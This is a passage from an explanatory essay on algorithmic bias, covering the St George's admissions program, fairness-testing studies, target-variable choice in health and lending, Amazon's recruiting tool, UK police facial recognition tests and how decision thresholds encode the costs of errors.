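His test could not have revealed the bias, because it measured how closely the program copied the panel, prejudices included. A version without the penalties would probably have disagreed with the panel slightly more often, and so would have seemed slightly worse.

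The make-up of the student body did not reveal the bias either. About 12 per cent of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. The program marked non-white applicants down, but Younge explains that many got in on their grades through clearing, the late round in which universities fill spare places once exam results are out. About 37 per cent of the school's non-white entrants came by that route, compared with 11 per cent of white entrants.

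### Creating bias and keeping it

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already there. The human selectors favoured white men, and an accurate copy of their decisions would do the same whether or not its programmer believed technology was neutral.

What people believe about a system may have more effect on how long its bias lasts. Roughly,

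total harm = people wronged per year × years before somebody corrects the system

and belief in neutrality could increase the second number without touching the first. The program at St George's screened every applicant for about four years, although Collier needed only a few minutes and two changes on a screen to expose it.

Automation also made the bias easier to prove. Collier and Burke had already published an article accusing several other London medical schools of racist and sexist selection, but the selectors there could deny it. The penalties at St George's were written into a program, which gave the commission concrete evidence.

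There are at least four ways in which belief in neutrality could keep a biased system running:

- Nobody tests for bias, because a neutral system would have none to find.
- Builders remove race or sex from the inputs and assume that this is enough.
- Managers dismiss complaints as misreadings of accurate output.
- Builders leave responsibility for the results to users.

Many teams test too little for fairness. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (De Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 people at a large South American software company whose projects included facial recognition and a sign language translator. They mostly improvised their fairness testing, and they blamed poor data, lack of time, a shortage of suitable tools and measures, gaps in their teams' knowledge and models whose workings they couldn't see. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness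 Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports much the same from 26 interviews covering 23 countries. Teams often put performance, deadlines and unfinished features ahead of fairness.

Neither study lists belief in neutrality among the obstacles. This is only weak evidence that the belief doesn't stop people testing, because De Souza Santos and colleagues asked participants how they identified bias in their systems. Anyone who thought there was none would have had to reject the question's premise to say so.

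The interviews also contain traces of something close to the data claim. Some of the practitioners whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed at first confused fairness with accuracy, and one person at the South American company described using accuracy and similar measures to rule out "apparent biases". Overall accuracy can't rule out bias, because it can hide poor results for a smaller group. If a system is right about 95 per cent of 900 people in one group and 60 per cent of 100 people in another, it is still right 91.5 per cent of the time overall. But a tester who makes this mistake may have no view on neutrality and may never have learned to split the results by group. A team that lacks time or training will behave just like a team that believes its system is neutral, and we can't tell them apart from the interviews. Nor do the interviews establish an association, because nobody measured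 the participants' belief in neutrality or the bias in their systems.

**Removing race or sex.** St George's is an odd example here, because its program used both openly. But it shows that leaving race off the application form does little to protect applicants, since the program could infer it from a surname and a birthplace. The commission recommended adding a question about race, because without one nobody could compare the racial makeup of a school's applicants with that of the students it accepted. Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which marked down women, is the better-known warning against relying on removing such information.

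Deletion is appealing because the remaining inputs can seem objective. Boufaied and colleagues themselves describe credit score and income as legitimate inputs to a loan decision because they are objective and relevant to the task. They may be, but they can still carry the effects of past discrimination. When deletion fails, though, we learn little about what the builder believed. A company might delete the field because its lawyers said so, or because it had no time for another fix. The evidence shows that deletion can fail, but not that people choose it because they believe in neutrality.

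**Complaints.** The best evidence that a belief in neutral data can protect a biased system comes from St George's. According to IEEE Spectrum, some staff were concerned about the lack of diversity among successful applicants, reviewed the program and noticed that it used names and birthplaces. Franglen answered with the data claim, assuring them that the rules came from data on past admissions and would have only a marginal effect. He may well have been sincere, since the rules did come from past admissions and 60 applicants out of 2,000 is only 3 per cent. But the penalties fell on particular groups, and 15 points could decide the outcome for an applicant near the cut-off.

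Other complaints at the school failed for different reasons. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and Collier quotes an internal memo in which Evans's line manager told him to keep them confidential in case Collier heard. That looks more like fear of a scandal than faith in a computer. When Collier wrote to the dean asking how the school selected students, the dean told him in a corridor that he would not understand the program and that everything was under review. The school later said it had not known that race was in the program and that nobody had raised the point when staff reviewed it, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts.

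Collier was a party to the dispute and wrote 34 years later, so we should treat his account with some caution, though the memo supports it. Whichever account is right, only Franglen's reply clearly relied on neutrality, and we can't know whether the reviewers would have stopped the program if he had admitted that the data were biased. Such replies can also be right. People do misread statistics, and in the later dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, both sides had correct figures.

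The deepfake developers who compared their software to paint and canvas left responsibility to users. But they also had practical reasons for not adding a filter, and there is no evidence that they would have built one if they had rejected the comparison. Most AI researchers in the University College London survey said that creators should answer for the effects of their systems, so the developers' attitude may be less common than critics suppose.

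At St George's, by contrast, users shifted responsibility to the machine. The commission found that many staff didn't know what the program contained, and that those who did know failed to report the bias. Many staff treated the program as unquestionable, so they never asked how it told applicants apart. This is the closest the case comes to showing that faith in a system prolonged its bias, but it concerns the people who used the program, not the person who wrote it. The commission recommended that everyone involved in selection find out what the software contains and that no one have sole charge of any stage, neither of which depends on anyone's beliefs about neutrality.

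No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure both developers' attitudes and the bias of their systems. Even if one found that developers who call technology neutral build more biased systems, those developers might also work for companies that give them less training, worse data and tighter deadlines, any of which could explain the result. To establish cause, researchers would have to change the beliefs of randomly chosen developers and then compare their systems with those of other developers.

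Bo Cowgill and Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Columbia University, together with Sandra Matz, used a similar method in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020). They asked people to imagine being managers deciding whether to adopt AI for hiring or lending, and randomly varied what participants read about AI bias beforehand. The best evidence on people who build AI systems, rather than buy them, comes from another experiment by Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, which changed programmers' data, knowledge and incentives.

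### An experiment with 400 programmers

Critics often blame algorithmic bias on biased programmers or biased data. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tried to measure how much each contributes. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers each to write a program that predicts people's mathematical ability from the kind of biographical facts found on a job application. About 80 per cent of the engineers were on a training course at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. The rest were freelancers hired online, with nearly four years' experience on average.

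Each program had to predict the scores of 20,000 people who were not in its training data, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. The researchers could check each prediction against the person's real score on an international test of adult skills. They also included pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender, which is close to what Collier did at the keyboard in 1986.

The engineers were randomly divided into four groups. One group received a representative sample as training data. The others received a realistically flawed sample, skewed against women and filled with people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call this a "dataset of convenience" in the registered plan.

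| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and engineers worked longer hours |
| Skewed | A reminder that bias was possible | Better accuracy, but mostly not through less bias |
| Skewed | The reminder and a plain guide to correcting a skewed sample | Less bias from engineers who understood the guide, but most didn't follow it |

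The main finding was that biased data caused most of the bias. But a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' effort. Those with representative data worked more hours and responded more strongly to incentives, which the researchers had randomly varied for the students by changing the accuracy needed to pass and the extra credit for doing better. Cowgill and colleagues think that an hour's work achieves more when the data are good, so engineers are willing to work more.

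The reminder's effect is easier to understand with a standard formula for prediction error:

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Variance is how widely the predictions scatter around their average, and noise is what no model could predict. Suppose a woman's true score is 260, and different programs predict scores from 230 to 270, averaging 250. If a reminder makes the programmers more careful, the predictions might narrow to between 245 and 255. They are now more accurate, but on average they still underrate her by ten points. The actual reminder also reduced variance much more than bias.

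The technical guide had mixed results. It explained in simple language how to correct for a sample that leaves some people out. Engineers who understood it reduced bias, but most did not follow the advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The four-page summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so a manager can't use it to judge how much a reminder or a guide would help.

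Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that women, members of ethnic minorities or people with low implicit-bias scores wrote less biased programs. The scores came from an implicit association test for unconscious links between gender and careers. The finding counts against the idea that a company can fix the bias in its models just by hiring different programmers. But only about 5 per cent of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment provides little evidence about those groups.

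Mixed teams might still help with accuracy. Engineers of the same sex tended to make similar errors, particularly men. If two models have the same error variance σ² and their errors have correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is

σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging two models' predictions halves the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) but doesn't reduce it if their errors are identical (ρ = 1). Combining a man's model with a woman's gave better predictions than combining two men's because the mixed pair's errors were less correlated. But averaging can't remove a bias that both models learned from the same data.

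The reminder is the experiment's nearest thing to a test of whether belief in neutrality makes systems more biased, because it challenged the assumption that data can be trusted. If that assumption had been the main obstacle to a fairer program, the reminder should have cut bias substantially. It mostly didn't, while engineers who understood the technical guide did better. This suggests that skill matters more than belief for someone who has to work with a skewed sample. However, a short reminder may not change a firm belief, and no one was asked whether technology is neutral, so it is unclear how many engineers firmly believed it.

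The study's design also limits what we can learn from it about belief. The engineers were rewarded for accuracy on a representative group of people, so correcting the bias was in their interest. Many real teams test a model on more of the same skewed data, where a biased model can score well.

More importantly, the researchers chose the data. Outside an experiment, somebody has to decide whether a convenient sample is good enough, and this is where a belief that data are neutral could do the most harm. Franglen's records contained the decisions of prejudiced selectors, and he had made those decisions the standard his program had to meet. The records already included enough women and people with foreign names, and a larger or more representative sample of those decisions would only have taught the program the same prejudice more precisely.

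## Choosing what to predict and what to learn from

Geoffrey Franglen wanted to find good medical students, but his program predicted which applicants the selection panel would pick. Most predictive systems involve a similar substitution, because databases don't directly record who is a "good student" or a "patient in need". Someone has to choose a recorded quantity as the target variable and past cases for the system to learn from. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) divides this work into three decisions: what to predict, which inputs to use and which people the predictions will cover.

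### How lead quality became a credit score

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe these decisions at a large American internet company where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months. One subsidiary, CarCorp (a pseudonym), collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold them to dealers as sales leads. Its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

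The staff disagreed about what made a good lead. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Dealers had different lending rules, so the obvious thing to predict was each dealer's own decisions, but few dealers shared these with CarCorp.

The team then tried credit scores. American law stopped CarCorp from getting exact scores without each person's consent, but it had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads. The ranges overlapped, because one supplier might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested a shortcut. Market research and trade wisdom held that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the team could simply predict who was above 500. By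 then they had made four substitutions:

lead quality → ability to get finance → dealers' decisions → credit score → score above 500

Each step was reasonable, but the last version would have treated some people very differently. If CarCorp matched people to dealers, someone with a score of 480 could still reach a lenient dealer, but with a cut-off at 500, dealers might never hear of them. Matching would also repeat any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, whereas the cut-off might introduce dealers to people they usually turn away, so Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching is fairer. The choice depends on whether it matters more to give each borrower the best chance of a loan or to change how dealers lend, and more data about leads wouldn't settle that.

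Nobody on the team openly debated the question. They changed the target because data were missing, the ranges were awkward and outside datasets cost money. This is one project at one company, but it shows that a value-laden choice can go unexamined even if nobody involved has a view on whether technology is neutral.

The project failed anyway. Too many people had scores between 476 and 525, and the models sorted them little better than chance. One analyst blamed the population. People came to CarCorp because they already had bad credit, for countless reasons that the data didn't record, such as divorce or gambling. A model that easily separates a score of 750 from one of 450 may be useless for separating 510 from 490.

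### What a measure leaves out

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use the social science term "construct" for something that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. They argue that many of the harms attributed to biased algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the quantity used to measure it. For example, an employer might measure the quality of its employees by their past salaries. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) points out that this would build existing gender and racial pay gaps into the definition of a good employee.

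Even income can be hard to measure. Britain's Universal Credit system counted a benefit claimant's earnings over a month that began when they applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in one month, and lose benefits as a result. Jacobs and Wallach say the developers could have caught this by checking whether a claimant's measured income changed when the month began on a different day.

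That is a test of reliability: a measure should give the same result if what it measures hasn't changed. They also cite an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though he is very unlikely to have improved that much.

A measure can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing, so social scientists also test validity. Machine learning engineers instead mostly test whether a model correctly predicts the chosen measure for new cases. A model could predict next year's salaries perfectly even if salary is a poor measure of quality.

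Researchers still use these tests on newer systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that developers use to evaluate written answers.

### Predicting cost in place of illness

The best-known example of a bad target comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The programmes are meant for the patients who would benefit most. The software's makers assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and measured need by the cost of care.

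Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared a widely used program's risk scores with patients' health. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The program predicted costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, so the program could predict costs well for both groups while underestimating how ill Black patients were.

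Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of the gap by simulating a selection without it. They replaced healthier White patients above the program's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This would raise the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The second figure is hypothetical, so it doesn't show what any replacement program achieved.

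The researchers also trained versions of the program on other targets. A version that predicted the number of active chronic conditions selected substantially more Black patients than one that predicted total cost, although the increase was smaller than in the simulation. Both versions used the same patients and much the same inputs, so the difference came from the choice of target.

Accurate predictions can produce this result. Suppose that doctors spend $1,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A, but only $700 on those in group B, who live further from a clinic. A programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $3,600.

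| Chronic conditions | Predicted cost, group A | Predicted cost, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3,000 | $2,100 |
| 4 | $4,000 (accepted) | $2,800 |
| 5 | $5,000 (accepted) | $3,500 |
| 6 | $6,000 (accepted) | $4,200 (accepted) |

Patients in group A qualify with four conditions, while those in group B need six. Every prediction is correct to the dollar, so an engineer who checked each group for errors would find none. Lowering the threshold to $2,800 would admit group B patients with four conditions, but also group A patients with three.

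Predicting the number of conditions would solve this problem. If the programme accepted everyone with at least four, both groups would face the same rule. It would then need places for the group B patients with four or five conditions, or it would have to raise the threshold to five and turn away group A patients with four, whom it used to accept.

The new target also has faults. It treats mild asthma and heart failure as equal, and it counts only the conditions doctors have diagnosed. If doctors diagnose only two thirds of the conditions in group B, a patient in that group needs six conditions to have four on record, which is the disadvantage the new target was supposed to remove.

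A hospital that is planning its budget has good reason to predict costs. If it runs the programme to save money, cost is also arguably closer to its aim than illness is. But it would still need to know whose costs the extra help would reduce, because a patient may be expensive for reasons that extra help cannot change.

Jacobs and Wallach used the study to illustrate several of their tests of validity:

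| Question about the measure | Answer for cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|
| Do the results look plausible? | Mostly, since sicker people usually cost more |
| Does it capture the concept, and only that? | No, because cost also depends on access to care |
| Does it vary with something it shouldn't? | Yes: only 18 per cent of selected patients were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average |
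| Does it predict related facts that the model didn't use? | Not equally: Black and White patients with similar predicted costs differed in health |

They think developers could have anticipated the problem by asking such questions, though it is easier to see in hindsight. But to answer the second question, the team needed only someone who knew that Americans have unequal access to doctors, not new data.

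### Checking the target

A team can start by writing down what it wants to know, what it will predict instead and when the two are likely to differ. The software's makers might have written: "We want to find the sickest patients. We will predict cost. This will fail for people who are ill but get little care." The exercise takes a few minutes, and the CarCorp team would have had to notice each change of target if they had done it. But a team can't write down a difference that none of its members know about.

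It also won't show whether the aim itself is bad. Some American universities predict how large a discount each applicant needs in order to enrol. In an example that Passi and Barocas quote, a university could give one poor student a $20,000 scholarship that covers full tuition, or divide the money among four richer students, who would each pay the remaining $15,000 a year and together bring in $240,000 over four years. The prediction may measure exactly what the university wants to know, but the poor student would still object to the university's goal.

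The team should also ask whose outcomes the data measure less accurately. Arrest records, for example, partly reflect whom the police watch. Passi and Barocas point out that ordinary testing can't reveal this problem, because the test cases usually contain the same wrong labels as the training data. Asking this can alert the team to the problem, but to measure its size they need an independent source, such as the medical records that Obermeyer and colleagues used.

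The strongest check is to train the system on two or three alternative targets and compare the people selected under each. The comparison shows who gains or loses under each definition. It fails when the targets share a flaw. Two risk scores based on arrests will probably agree, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement gives false reassurance. A team also cannot test a target for which it has no data, which is why CarCorp gave up on dealers' decisions as a target. When the targets lead to different selections, somebody still has to decide who should get the places.

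### Amazon's recruiting tool

A system can have a sensible target and still learn the wrong patterns from past cases. In 2014 Amazon began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, is based on accounts from five people who knew the project. The team, in Edinburgh, created 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs.

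The models learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs favoured men. The system marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

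Amazon edited the programs to treat the terms it had found as neutral, but it couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people and gave almost random results. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it didn't dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

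A shortage of women in the data doesn't by itself bias a system against them, although people often cite the Amazon case as proof that it does. Suppose that 900 men and 100 women apply for jobs and a company hires a tenth of each. A model trained to predict who got hired would have no basis for preferring men, even though they sent most of the CVs. Amazon's models must have marked women down either because past recruiters favoured men or because the models rewarded applicants for resembling the typical CV. Dastin's sources didn't make clear which. The difference matters because adding more women's CVs might stop a model from rewarding resemblance but, as at St George's, wouldn't correct prejudiced decisions.

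The report also doesn't give figures for how large the bias was. It is good evidence that Amazon's engineers found a problem they couldn't confidently fix, but weaker evidence of how many women the tool would have harmed. Companies now use language models to screen applicants, which raises this problem and new ones.

### Why deleting sex doesn't remove it

A small example makes Amazon's difficulty with individual words easier to see. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 equally able applicants, half of them women. Its managers hired 50 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. On their CVs, 200 of the women and none of the men mention a women's club or college, while 300 men and 100 women use the word "executed". Neither term affected the managers' decisions, which depended only on the applicants' sex.

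A simple model scores each applicant by the percentage of similar past applicants whom the managers hired. Even with sex deleted from the data, the model can still use whether an applicant mentioned the club. The managers hired 60 of the 200 people who mentioned it (30 per cent) and 340 of the other 800 (42.5 per cent), so applicants score either 30 or 42.5. All the men score 42.5 because none of them mentioned the club, while the women average 37.5.

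| What the model can use | Average score, men | Average score, women |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 50 | 30 |
| Women's club or college | 42.5 | 37.5 |
| The word "executed" | 41.7 | 38.3 |
| None of these | 40 | 40 |

Deleting sex reduces the gap from 20 points to 5. Deleting the club as well still leaves a gap of more than three points, because the model can use a verb with no obvious connection to women. A real CV contains hundreds of terms, and a model that combines many weak proxies can infer sex almost as well as if the CV stated it.

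A company can't solve this by deleting everything that differs between men and women. Years of experience, for example, differ because women more often take time out to raise children, but experience can also make someone better at the job. Deciding which of these inputs to keep requires a value judgment. Some are directly related to the work and others, like the verb, are barely related to it, but many fall in between.

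Deleting group membership from the data can even make a system less fair. Suppose the hospital with the two groups of patients now predicts the number of chronic conditions from past spending. A patient who cost $7,000 has seven conditions if she is in group A and ten if she is in group B. A model without data on group membership must give both patients the same estimate, somewhere between seven and ten, so it underestimates how sick the group B patient is. Including the group would correct this error. However, the law may forbid an organisation to use race or sex in this way, and some people object to it on principle even when it helps the disadvantaged group.

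Developers can test a model by keeping race and sex in a separate file, whether or not the model uses them, and comparing the scores of different groups. A company that never records them can't make this comparison, as the inquiry into St George's recognised. The comparison would reveal the five-point gap in the example, but it couldn't show that the gap was unfair. That would require knowing that the applicants were equally able, which we know here only because we invented them.

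### Whose faces a system recognises

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial face recognition programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. It used photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries, sorted by sex and skin tone. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The study changed how people test such systems because it revealed a difference that a single accuracy figure for everyone had hidden.

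Those programs are now outdated, and guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them. More recent evidence comes from Britain, where police compare images of unknown suspects, often from security cameras, with custody photographs. They search about 19 million custody photographs some 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software they used, which was made by Cognitec.

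The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and some police cadets. It placed them among about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers of men and women from Asian, Black and White groups. When the right person was in the database and the software simply listed its closest matches, it put that person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

Differences between groups appeared when the person was not in the database. In that case, the software should report no match, but it may return an innocent person who looks similar. How often this happens depends on the match threshold, which is how similar two faces must be for the software to report a match.

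| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database produced a false match about 100 times as often as a search for a White woman. The exact ratio is uncertain, because the test included only 60 Black women and false matches for White women were very rare, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Black men had far fewer false matches than Black women, which testing by race alone would have hidden.

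A false match harms the person the software wrongly returns, who may become a suspect and is usually of the same race and sex as the person in the suspect's photograph. The laboratory points out that the mix of people the police search for can affect who appears in the results more than the software's bias does. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women were 37 per cent of the top false matches when the searches covered all six groups equally, but 9 per cent when the searches followed the pattern of police arrests.

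Black women made up only about 1 per cent of those arrests, while white men made up 69 per cent and accounted for 29 per cent of the false matches. So even with a realistic mix of searches, Black women appeared among the false matches about nine times as often as their share of arrests would suggest.

The police haven't disclosed their threshold, but the Home Office says that at the setting the police use, the software finds the right person more than 99 per cent of the time. In the laboratory's test, that rate corresponds to a threshold of roughly 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large.

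Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained that the share of searches with possible matches had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. The figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. The chiefs knew about the bias and accepted it to get more leads, so a belief that the software was neutral can't explain their decision.

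### A better algorithm and its limits

Face recognition does not have to produce biased results. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports the same test on the software the Home Office had chosen as a replacement. Over a range of thresholds, the software found the right person every time and returned no false matches for any group. Differences between groups appeared only outside that range. At a much stricter threshold, for example, it found 95.3 per cent of Black men and 90.2 per cent of Black women.

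A perfect score also means the test was too easy to reveal the software's weaknesses. The lighting varied, but the volunteers' faces were all in focus and usually turned towards the camera, unlike many faces in security footage. The laboratory notes that police may need to adjust the threshold for images of different quality.

The Home Office says trained staff check every possible match, and that police must look for other evidence before they act. In November 2026, police inspectors found that some investigators didn't know this. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report, adds that the inspectors still found the software more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some users had also uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces.

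A false facial recognition match can seriously harm the person it identifies. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that police held Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, for nearly ten hours over a burglary in a city he had never visited, after the software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. Better accuracy for minorities would not have prevented a case in the United States where, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, police wrongly jailed a White grandmother from Tennessee for nearly six months after a false match.

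### Recording where data came from

Testing a system on each group separately can show that it works worse for some people, but not why. The laboratory tested the finished Cognitec software and didn't examine the photographs it had learned from. Critics usually blame training data with too few dark-skinned faces, which is plausible, but the cause could also be how the software represents a face or what its makers rewarded during training.

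A record of the training data would at least narrow the possibilities. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and several colleagues, proposes that every dataset come with written answers to questions about why its creators made it, whom it includes, how they collected and labelled it, and which uses they advise against. The idea comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet describing how it behaves and under what conditions.

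The laboratory's description of its test photographs works much like a datasheet. It gives the volunteers' ages, sexes and ethnic groups, the cameras, the lighting and the terms of consent. A police force can see from it that the test provides little evidence about blurred images, and that the "mixed and other" category had only 24 people, for whom the laboratory reported no separate results.

A datasheet for Amazon's CVs might have recorded that most came from men. If past recruiters had favoured men, the datasheet would have been less likely to record that, because the recruiters probably wouldn't have described their decisions that way. Datasheets are good for spotting people missing from the data, but they often don't reveal wrong labels. They also help only those who see them. The Information Commissioner's Office complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial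 recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias in the police software until late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs learned of it.

Even complete records describe the past. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that a calculation from social data gives a true prediction only if the future is exactly like the past, because society, unlike the weather, doesn't follow physical laws. That condition is too strong. A lender's model can work if debts and income still predict missed payments about as well as they used to. But Rehak is right that nobody can verify from the old records alone that they still do, and a datasheet can only show users how old the data are.

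### Deciding not to build

A team can decide not to build a system if no available target is close enough to the aim, or no dataset is good enough to learn from. Amazon and CarCorp both stopped, but largely because their models didn't work. If CarCorp's model had accurately sorted people into those above and below a score of 500, the company would probably have used it. Passi and Barocas found no sign that anyone would have asked whether 500 was the right target.

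Stopping a project is easier before the system is in use than after people have come to rely on it, as the police forces' complaints about lost leads show. A team could therefore agree at the start on what would make it stop, such as a target that fails a comparison with independent records, or a gap between groups above a certain size. This wouldn't catch problems that appear only in use. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Essex police suspended live facial recognition cameras they had already deployed, because a study had found that the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people.

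Deciding not to build a system also reflects values, because somebody will still make the decisions. If a hospital abandons its software, doctors may choose which patients to refer for extra help, and they may favour those they see most often. The hospital should compare the software with what the doctors would do, which it can do only if it has kept records of their decisions too.

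## Choosing which errors to accept

British police chiefs raised the match threshold of their face recognition software, then lowered it again a month later. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people the police are looking for, and a lower one does the reverse. Anyone who sets a threshold for an imperfect model has to make the same choice between errors.

### What each mistake costs

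A false positive is someone the system flags who doesn't have the predicted outcome, such as a loan applicant who would have repaid. A false negative is someone with the outcome whom the system misses. Call the costs of these mistakes C_FP and C_FN, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If a person has probability q of the outcome, acting is a mistake with probability 1 − q, and not acting is a mistake with probability q. Acting therefore has the lower expected cost when

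(1 − q) × C_FP < q × C_FN

which rearranges to

q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This follows from a more general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected harm. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed offender, the threshold is 0.9.

Software often sets the threshold without anybody asking how bad each mistake would be. In scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, a yes-or-no classifier uses a threshold of 0.5 unless the programmer changes it. The library's documentation page *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* calls this default "most likely not optimal". Its example uses German credit data in which accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one. By the rule above, that lender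 should refuse anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of being a bad borrower. A programmer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 has treated the two mistakes as equally bad, perhaps without thinking about it.

The rule can also be used to work out the relative costs that a threshold implies. A lender that refuses everyone above a 15 per cent risk of default is behaving as if a bad loan were 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times as costly as turning away a good borrower. Its managers may be surprised by that number and may disagree about whose costs it should include. Refusing a good borrower costs the lender some interest, but it may cost the borrower a car and the job she needed it for. Counting her loss raises C_FP and therefore the threshold.

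In criminal justice, thresholds can vary widely. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging somebody. Those ratios imply flagging people once their probability of reoffending reaches about 28 or 6 per cent, respectively. Someone who thinks a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed offender would set the threshold at 90 per cent. As with the cut-off for foster care, data alone can't settle which threshold is right.

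### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, applied this reasoning to science in general. Others had already argued that science involves values because scientists choose which problems to study and have human prejudices. Rudner thought these arguments were weak, because an opponent could reply that choosing a problem comes before the science starts and that good scientists keep their prejudices out of their work.

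His own argument is about the scientific method itself. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely proves one, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison, but we would accept being less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

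Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. Suppose tests make it very likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That might be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate children. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Using the strictest standard for everyone doesn't help, because it is too strict for the monkeys.

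Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. This is consistent, but it leaves unclear what scientists should report, and Jeffrey considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that physics textbooks list laws without probabilities.

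Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Steele argues that these scientists can't avoid value judgements in practice because they have to communicate their results in a usable form. A company that sells risk scores is in much the same position.

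### Does supplying only a score protect its builder?

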